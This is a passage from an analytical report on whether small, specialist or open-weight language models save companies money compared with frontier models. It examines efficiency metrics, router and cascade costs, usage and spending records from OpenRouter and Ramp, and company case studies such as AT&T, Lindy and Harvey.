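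Platt and Nayak give no score for GPT-4o on the questions they used to test the tuned model, so their saving can't be weighed against any difference in quality. The tuned model got 75% of 100 hand-checked answers right and 70.8% of 500 that software checked. The cost comparison also assumes that a language model has to read all the ship records. Some of the example questions, such as which ships near Los Angeles turned by more than 45 degrees in the past hour, look like ordinary database queries. A large model could write the query and read only the result, which would cost a small fraction of either estimate.

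Comparisons with old models make other savings look larger too. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini, 2026) reports that its banking model costs 20 to 50 times less than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. A company choosing now would compare it with current models, including cheap ones. Falling prices can also wipe out an expected saving after the company has spent the money. If Gemini's price fell by 44%, the diagnosis agent would no longer save anything, and handling more cases would not recover the outlay.

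### Scores that combine accuracy with speed and memory

Some studies replace money with a single efficiency score. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis*, compared 16 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and concluded that models of 0.5 to 3 billion gave the best balance on all five of their tasks. Their score is

PER = (accuracy × throughput × memory × latency)^(1/4)

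They first rescale each of the four measures so that the best model in the group scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Throughput is the work done per second on each chip, and latency is the delay. Lower memory use and latency score higher.

The score favours small models because three of its four measures (throughput, memory and latency) tend to be better in smaller models. On a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model got 38% right, nearly the worst result in the group, so its rescaled accuracy was 0.04. It was best on the other three measures, which gave it a score of 0.04^(1/4), or about 0.45. The most accurate model, with 70 billion parameters, got 92% right and scored 0.07.

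Rescaling also gives the worst model on any one measure an overall score of zero, however good it is on the others. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was the most accurate on tests of reading and common sense, but its overall score was zero on both. Adding a bigger, slower model to the comparison would raise the other large models' scores without any change in how they perform.

A score like this could help someone choose a model for a phone, where memory and speed are hard limits. A company with access to a data centre can turn memory and speed into money and compare cost per correct result. If a company retries a task until it succeeds, each attempt costs c, checking it costs k, and the chance of success is p, then on average

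cost per success = (c + k) / p

Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, used a similar measure on 10 models in 2026, but without adding a cost for checking. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had the lowest cost per success, at $0.054, about a twelfth of GPT-5.5's. It also had the worst pass rate, 33%, so it needed about three attempts for each success. If checking each attempt took 50 cents' worth of a person's time, it would add $1.50 per success, nearly 30 times the cost of the model. The formula also assumes that every task eventually succeeds, which was far from true on Harbor-Index.

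### Routers and cascades

A company can also use both kinds of model. A router reads each request and chooses which model will answer it. A cascade sends every request to the small model, checks the answer, and escalates to a larger model if it fails. With a router, the company pays for only one answer per request, but the router has to estimate difficulty from the request alone. A cascade can use the small model's answer to decide whether to escalate, but the company pays for two answers whenever it does.

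If the small call costs s, the check k and the large call L, and the cascade escalates a share e of requests, then the average cost is

cost = s + k + e × L

A cascade sends each request to a small model, checks the answer, and escalates some requests to a large model. If the small model costs 1 per request, the check 1 and the large model 20, escalating 30% of requests costs 8 per request on average, 60% less than sending everything to the large model. Escalating 90% costs 20 and saves nothing. If a person does the checking, the check alone may cost more than the large model, in which case the cascade can't save money at any escalation rate.

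A faulty check lowers quality by letting the small model's mistakes through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small model gets 80% of requests right and the large one 95%. A good check catches 70% of the small model's errors, a poor check catches 30%, and both wrongly reject 10% of its correct answers.

| Set-up | Correct | Cost of models and checks | Total if each error costs 100 | Total if each error costs 1,000 |
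|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 80.0% | 1.0 | 21.0 | 201.0 |
| Cascade with the poor check | 85.3% | 4.8 | 19.5 | 151.8 |
| Cascade with the good check | 92.9% | 6.4 | 13.5 | 77.4 |
| Large model alone | 95.0% | 20.0 | 25.0 | 70.0 |

The cascade with the poor check looks cheaper because it escalates fewer requests, but that comparison leaves out the cost of its mistakes. Once each error is expensive enough, the large model alone is the best choice. These numbers overstate how well both cascades would do, since the requests that reach the large model are likely to be the hard ones, and it would get fewer than 95% of them right. A small model is also a poor choice for the check, because the small models in the terminal tests were bad at recognising their own failures.

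Walmart's classifier had a more useful signal in its confidence score. Mathur and colleagues accepted its label when its confidence was at least 0.5 and sent the other answers to GPT-3.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5%, compared with 96% for the classifier alone. GPT-3.5 performed worse than the classifier overall but helped with the answers the classifier was unsure about. The combination cost 4.4% as much as using GPT-3.5 for every answer, excluding the cost of the labels, and saved about $15 per 10,000 answers.

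Braintrust (2026), which sells tools for testing agents, reports a similar pattern for 10,000 support tickets a month. Cheap models alone resolved 68 to 70% of tickets. Sending everything to a frontier model cost $161 and resolved about 85%, while escalating only when necessary cost $135 and resolved about 93%. Escalation therefore saves $26 a month on models. If a person handles each unresolved ticket at, say, $5, the 800 extra resolved tickets save about $4,000.

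### How well routers work

Researchers usually compare a router with the single model that does best on average and with an ideal router that always picks a model that will answer correctly. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 10 routing methods on data from 33 models and 21 sets of questions. Several recent methods, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did not reliably beat the best single model or match its accuracy for less money. The comparison somewhat favors the single model, because the researchers chose it after seeing all the results, while a company would have to choose it in advance.

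The routers fell far short of the ideal one. In the part of the study that used 20 models of about 7 billion parameters, no more than three models could answer each of 410 test questions, 12% of the total. Two of the best routers got fewer than a quarter of those questions right. Most of the routers' success came from recognising a question's subject, such as mathematics or code, and sending it to a model that is good at that subject. A simple method that grouped similar questions did about as well as methods that trained a neural network. For an agent, this suggests that using a fixed model for each type of call, as in the home-automation study, may give much of the benefit of routing.

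*LLMRouter* (2026) seems more favourable. It found that always calling the largest model cost the most and gave only mediocre results, because smaller models solved many of the questions that the largest one failed. Learned routers gave better results at lower cost. The two studies are compatible because the largest model in a group is not always the best, which can make it an easier baseline to beat. *LLMRouter* also found that the best router depended on the weight given to cost. On general language tasks, one router ranked first when only quality counted and tenth of eleven when cost counted most. A company therefore has to test routers at its own balance of cost and quality.

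A router's savings, like a specialist model's, depend on the model it replaces. *LLMRank* (2025) came within 1.8% of the quality of GPT-4-1106 at nearly a twelfth of the cost. But GPT-4-1106 dates from November 2023, and by 2025 a company could have saved a lot just by switching to a newer model.

Chaos Labs' *Task-level routing across the GPT-5.6 model family* (2026) gives a more relevant figure for current models. Its router sent 100 customer-service tasks to one of three OpenAI models, in roughly equal numbers, and completed 66% of the tasks at $0.625 each. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, completed one task fewer, so the two performed about equally, but the router cost 52% less. Chaos Labs was testing its own product, and it calculated the result afterwards from recorded runs, not live use.

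Switching models in the middle of a task can cost more than it saves. The engineer Tyler Folkman (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol work on each of a few programming tasks until its first successful edit, then gave the conversation to a cheaper model. This cost $11.12 and produced three passing results, while Sol alone produced four for $2.74. The second model had to reread everything the first had read, so the same input was paid for twice. The test was small and covered only part of a method whose developers had reported 97% of Sol's pass rate at 61% of its cost. Similarly, a cheaper document reader had raised the invoice agent's computation by 68%.

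### Matching a frontier model at 7% of the inference cost

Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, achieves a large saving without relying on an old baseline. The December 2026 experiment used a banking benchmark to test whether cheaper models could do as well as a frontier model with better instructions. Because one prompt can leave different models open to different mistakes, Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model and, in one set-up, sent difficult situations to a larger one. The article reports success on tasks held back from this process, along with the full cost of running the models, at three budget levels.

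The 7% covers only inference, the cost of running the models, and leaves out the developers' time. Suppose that adapting the instructions costs $20,000. A company that spends $1,000 a month on a frontier model would save $930 a month and recover the $20,000 in almost two years. A company that spends $50,000 a month would recover it in less than two weeks. Either company would also have to repeat some of the work whenever it changed models, because the instructions fit one model's particular mistakes.

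The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, since the failures show what to change in the instructions. A benchmark has an answer key for this, but a bank would need staff to review conversations or would have to rely on customer complaints. Some customers who get a wrong answer never complain.

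## What companies run and pay for

Cost studies estimate what a company could save by changing models, while usage and spending records show which models companies chose and sometimes what they paid. These records can't show whether a choice was right, because they don't distinguish a company whose work requires a frontier model from one that pays for it only because nobody there has tested a cheaper model.

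### Small models on OpenRouter

One of the largest public records of model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from more than 60 providers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They could see which model handled each request and how many tokens the request used, but not its text.

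Open models, whose weights anyone can download, grew their share of all tokens to about a third by late 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues classed these models as small if they had fewer than 15 billion parameters, medium from 15 to 70 billion, and large from 70 billion up. Small models' share of open-model tokens fell over the year, even though developers kept releasing new ones, while the shares of medium and large models rose. The medium group hardly existed before Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that small models may no longer dominate the use of open models.

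Some of the shift may be towards models that still run on a consumer device. The study counts gpt-oss-120b as large, for example, though it runs at a practical speed on a top-end laptop.

The decline is also weak evidence about routine business tasks. Roleplay, such as interactive stories, took about 52% of open-model tokens, and programming took 15 to 20%. The size groups also leave out closed models, so if a company moved its message sorting from an 8-billion-parameter open model to OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, those tokens would drop out of the size comparison.

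Counting tokens also gives long requests more weight. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, so one counts as much as a hundred sorting calls of 200 tokens each. Programming grew from about 11% of all OpenRouter tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study. This growth reduces the share of tokens going to models that handle short requests, even if nobody stops using them.

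### Models that the records miss

OpenRouter's data doesn't include companies that run a model on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people most often run small models this way, so total use of small models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell. In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, Mozilla.ai makes this its main objection to the study. It calls it "highly probable" that small models are widely used for jobs such as translation on a user's own device, but it gives no count, and the post promotes Mozilla.ai's own tool for tracking local use. The objection is a good reason not to read the OpenRouter trend as a fall in total small-model use, but it isn't evidence of growth.

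OpenRouter's data also leave out many specialist models that companies rent. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, OpenRouter hosts no fine-tuned models, while such models account for 95% of the tokens at Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers. Fireworks says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times as many as OpenRouter. If Activant's percentage and Fireworks' total are both right, fine-tuned models at Fireworks handle about 24 trillion tokens a day.

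This is the best sign that companies use tuned models on a large scale. But Fireworks has a commercial interest in the figure, and a fine-tuned model can be large or have a broad job such as programming. Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter handles 5 to 10% of the world's tokens, which would give Fireworks 45 to 90% and leave little for OpenAI, Google and everyone else. OpenRouter's share is therefore probably well below 5%, and its data are a narrower sample than that estimate suggests.

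### Token share and spending share

Use of open models has grown a lot since the OpenRouter study. In August 2026 they handled 56% of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service, up from 7% the previous December. Those figures come from 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on Financial Times reporting. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash became the most used model in September after its usage rose 172% in a week, according to Mills's *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (2026).

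Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses, so it can see what they pay AI companies. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that four frontier model lines, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, received 69.5% of this spending in October 2026, up from 67.7% in September. Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, reports that open models received about 1% of business AI spending, not counting models that companies run themselves.

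Prices explain much of the gap. In July 2026 a million words cost $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek, according to Constantin (2026), in *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk*. If open models handle a share t of the tokens, and a closed-model token costs r times as much as an open-model one, the open models' share of spending is

s = t / (t + (1 − t)r)

If open models handle 56% of tokens (t), as on Vercel, and closed models cost about 57 times as much (r), as Constantin's prices imply, open models account for about 2% of spending. If closed models cost only 10 times as much, the share is 11%. This is only an illustration, since Vercel and Ramp have different customers, but it shows that open models can handle most of the tokens and still account for very little of the spending.

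By the same arithmetic, if frontier models' tokens cost ten times as much as other models' tokens, their 69.5% share of spending would pay for about 19% of all tokens. Cheaper models could then be handling the remaining 81%.

Falling prices make spending an even less reliable measure of use. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 21% in a month, while total AI spending rose 1.65%. If token spending rose at about the same rate, token use grew by more than a quarter.

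Kharazian also reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive through Ramp. Most of these businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The 69.5% therefore reflects how technology companies write software more than how anyone processes invoices. Customer support teams' share of that spending grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Their work is closer to the routine jobs that suit a specialist model, and Kharazian expects such teams to rely on cheaper and faster models.

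Kharazian attributes companies' cuts in their AI bills mostly to lower prices, and rejects the popular idea that the cuts come from switching to lightweight models. In Ramp's data, frontier models (those that cost more than $15 per million output tokens) account for 25.2% of a company's AI spending after the first month in which it spends $100 on AI, and 64% by month 21.

This shows that customers buy more expensive models as they gain experience, but not that they use them for everything. A company that kept all its message sorting on a cheap model and added an expensive programming agent would show the same rise.

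Kharazian also found little sign that agents work around the clock. Sundays accounted for 6.3% of weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as their share of card purchases, and Kharazian concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use. If so, the automated, high-volume work that Belcak and colleagues have in mind for specialist models may still be a small part of what companies buy. But the weekly pattern is not conclusive, because an automated invoice process would also slow down at weekends if suppliers send invoices on working days.

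### Four companies that changed models

A company can switch to an open-weight model without switching to a small one, and it can use either kind without training it for a task. Press coverage of the changes that several companies described in 2026 tends to treat them all as a move to cheap, small models.

| Company | Moved to open weights | Moved to a small model | Trained a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
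| AT&T | Yes, for about 40% of its AI use | Unclear | Yes, for some telecoms work |
| Tinder | Yes, for some users' requests | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lindy | Yes, for most of its traffic | No | No, it tuned its prompts |
| Harvey | Yes | No | Yes, on top of a large model |

AT&T, the American telecoms company, had used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for customer service, call transcription and programming. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that open models made up 20% of AT&T's AI use by May 2026 and later 40%. The company wants open models to handle 65 to 70% of its tokens, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*.

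AT&T's use of closed models has probably still grown. Its total use rose from 8 billion to 45 billion tokens a day. If the 40% refers to tokens, closed models now handle 27 billion a day, more than three times the company's earlier total. Even if open models' share reached 70%, closed models would handle 13.5 billion. This fits the more modest goal described in The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*, which is to keep employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat by using more open models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. The Nemotron family includes a model with 550 billion parameters, so an open model isn't necessarily a small one.

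Some of AT&T's savings come from choosing models more carefully. Its router picks the most cost-effective model for each task, accounting for discounts on repeated prompts (AT&T, 2026). Routing employees' requests to cheaper models cut the cost of programming and some other tasks by as much as 56%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). That figure is the best case and doesn't apply to the company's whole AI bill.

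AT&T is also the clearest case of a large company training specialist models. It has a family of telecoms models called OTel and more than 100 generative models in production, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T's AI advice* (2026). 机器之心 reports that open models tuned on AT&T's data match or beat closed ones on some specific tasks. The 40% figure covers general open models as well as tuned ones, so it doesn't measure the share of work that specialist models do.

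In January 2026, the dating service Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, doesn't want to see another tenfold rise, and the company has started sending some users' requests to open models.

Kuruvila also said that frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable are already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. Even stronger models would add little on those tasks, so Tinder has less reason to pay extra once open models catch up with today's frontier. The 90% figure doesn't show how many of the tasks a small model could do, so it doesn't support the position paper's estimates that small specialists could take over 40 to 70% of an agent's calls.

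In 2026 the startup Lindy, which sells an assistant that writes emails and manages calendars, moved most of its traffic from Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini to DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open general model. The move cut the cost of running models on that traffic by about 90%, according to Škvorc, in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's Flash models are lighter than its flagships, but they are still large models that run in a data centre.

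Changing the model's name in the software was easy, and most of the work was checking that users would not notice. Lindy's engineers collected replayable real tasks, ran several models on them, and adjusted the prompts until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched those of the old models. The same model scored differently depending on which company hosted it, perhaps because some hosts used quantised versions. The engineers then gave DeepSeek a small share of live traffic, starting with staff and a few customers, and increased that share while monitoring test scores and customer retention.

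The live trial mattered because an earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had passed the replayed tests and then failed with real users, one of whom said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight. Lindy's results are better evidence than most company accounts because Lindy also watched how users behaved after the switch. But Škvorc gives no figures for customer retention or engineers' time, so the 90% covers only the cost of running the models.

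Škvorc writes that Lindy, which switched from Claude to Deepseek, still runs Claude Sonnet when a user selects it or a harder job needs it. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek* therefore overstates the change. The article also reports that AI had cost the 25-person company more than its staff did, and that its chief executive, Flo Crivello, would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices.

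Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, saw its gross margin fall from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026, which meant that the direct costs of serving customers were $1.50 for every dollar of revenue. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own specialist model on Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). The head-to-head tests did not include large specialist models, but Harvey's case suggests that they can make commercial sense when running costs are high enough.

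These four companies are not typical, because a company that saved money has more reason to talk about it than one that tried an open model and went back. In August 2026, PwC's chief AI engineer, Scott Likens, said clients were discussing open models a lot but not yet using them at scale (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). The software company Smartsheet told Kulp it still mostly used Anthropic's and Amazon's models.

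Some companies choose open models for reasons that have little to do with price or accuracy. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, switches between open and closed models depending on how sensitive a task is, and keeps customers' data away from external frontier models. In a usage record, its open-model tokens would look the same as those of a company trying to save money.

### Cheap general models

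A company can also cut its bill by switching to a cheaper general model from its current provider. In *Small Models Have Arrived* (2026), Calvin French-Owen, who co-founded the software company Segment, informally tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by asking it to research a person and build a website of news chosen for them. The job cost about 10 cents, compared with about $1 for the previous generation of mid-priced models, and French-Owen called the results "pretty decent". "Small" in the title refers to price and speed, since Luna runs on OpenAI's servers.

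For a job like this, even a specialist that cost nothing to run could save only 10 cents, when a year earlier it might have saved a dollar. The company would therefore need about ten times as many jobs to recover what it spent on labels and training.

Prices continued to fall in September 2026. OpenAI told Axios that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna would cut costs for its top business customers by 50%. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Kharazian thinks open models have contributed to such cuts by limiting what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, much as low-cost airlines limit other airlines' fares. If that is right, companies can benefit from open models without using them, and open models' 1% share of spending understates their effect.

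Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, lists efficient models for specific business uses, alongside cheaper general models, as a threat to the leading companies' revenue growth. Price cuts on general models hurt a specialist least when its advantage is accuracy. For example, tuned models beat GPT-5.4 at relation extraction partly because they had learned the annotators' conventions, and a lower price for GPT-5.4 would not have changed that.

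### Gartner's forecast for 2027

In April 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose large ones. It argued that general models become less accurate when a task depends on a particular business's context, and that smaller models respond faster and need less computing power.

The forecast is hard to check because Gartner doesn't say whether "usage volume" means tokens, calls or something else. Gartner also says that companies can create specialised models through retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a large general model given a company's manuals might count as specialised.

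If "specialists" means small fine-tuned models and "volume" means tokens, the forecast looks unlikely to come true on time. Specialists would have to process at least three quarters of the tokens handled by both kinds of model, a ratio of 3 to 1. AT&T has gone further than most companies, but even if all its open-model tokens went to specialists, the ratio would be 40 to 60, or about 0.7 to 1. At its 70% target, the ratio would be 2.3 to 1.

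The forecast is further off when measured by spending, since four frontier model lines receive more than two thirds of the money in Ramp's data. The data doesn't cover models that companies run themselves, but those would have to cost more than all the rest combined to change that conclusion.

The forecast could still be right if usage is measured in calls, because calls to specialist models are often short and many run on companies' own machines, where neither Ramp nor OpenRouter can count them.
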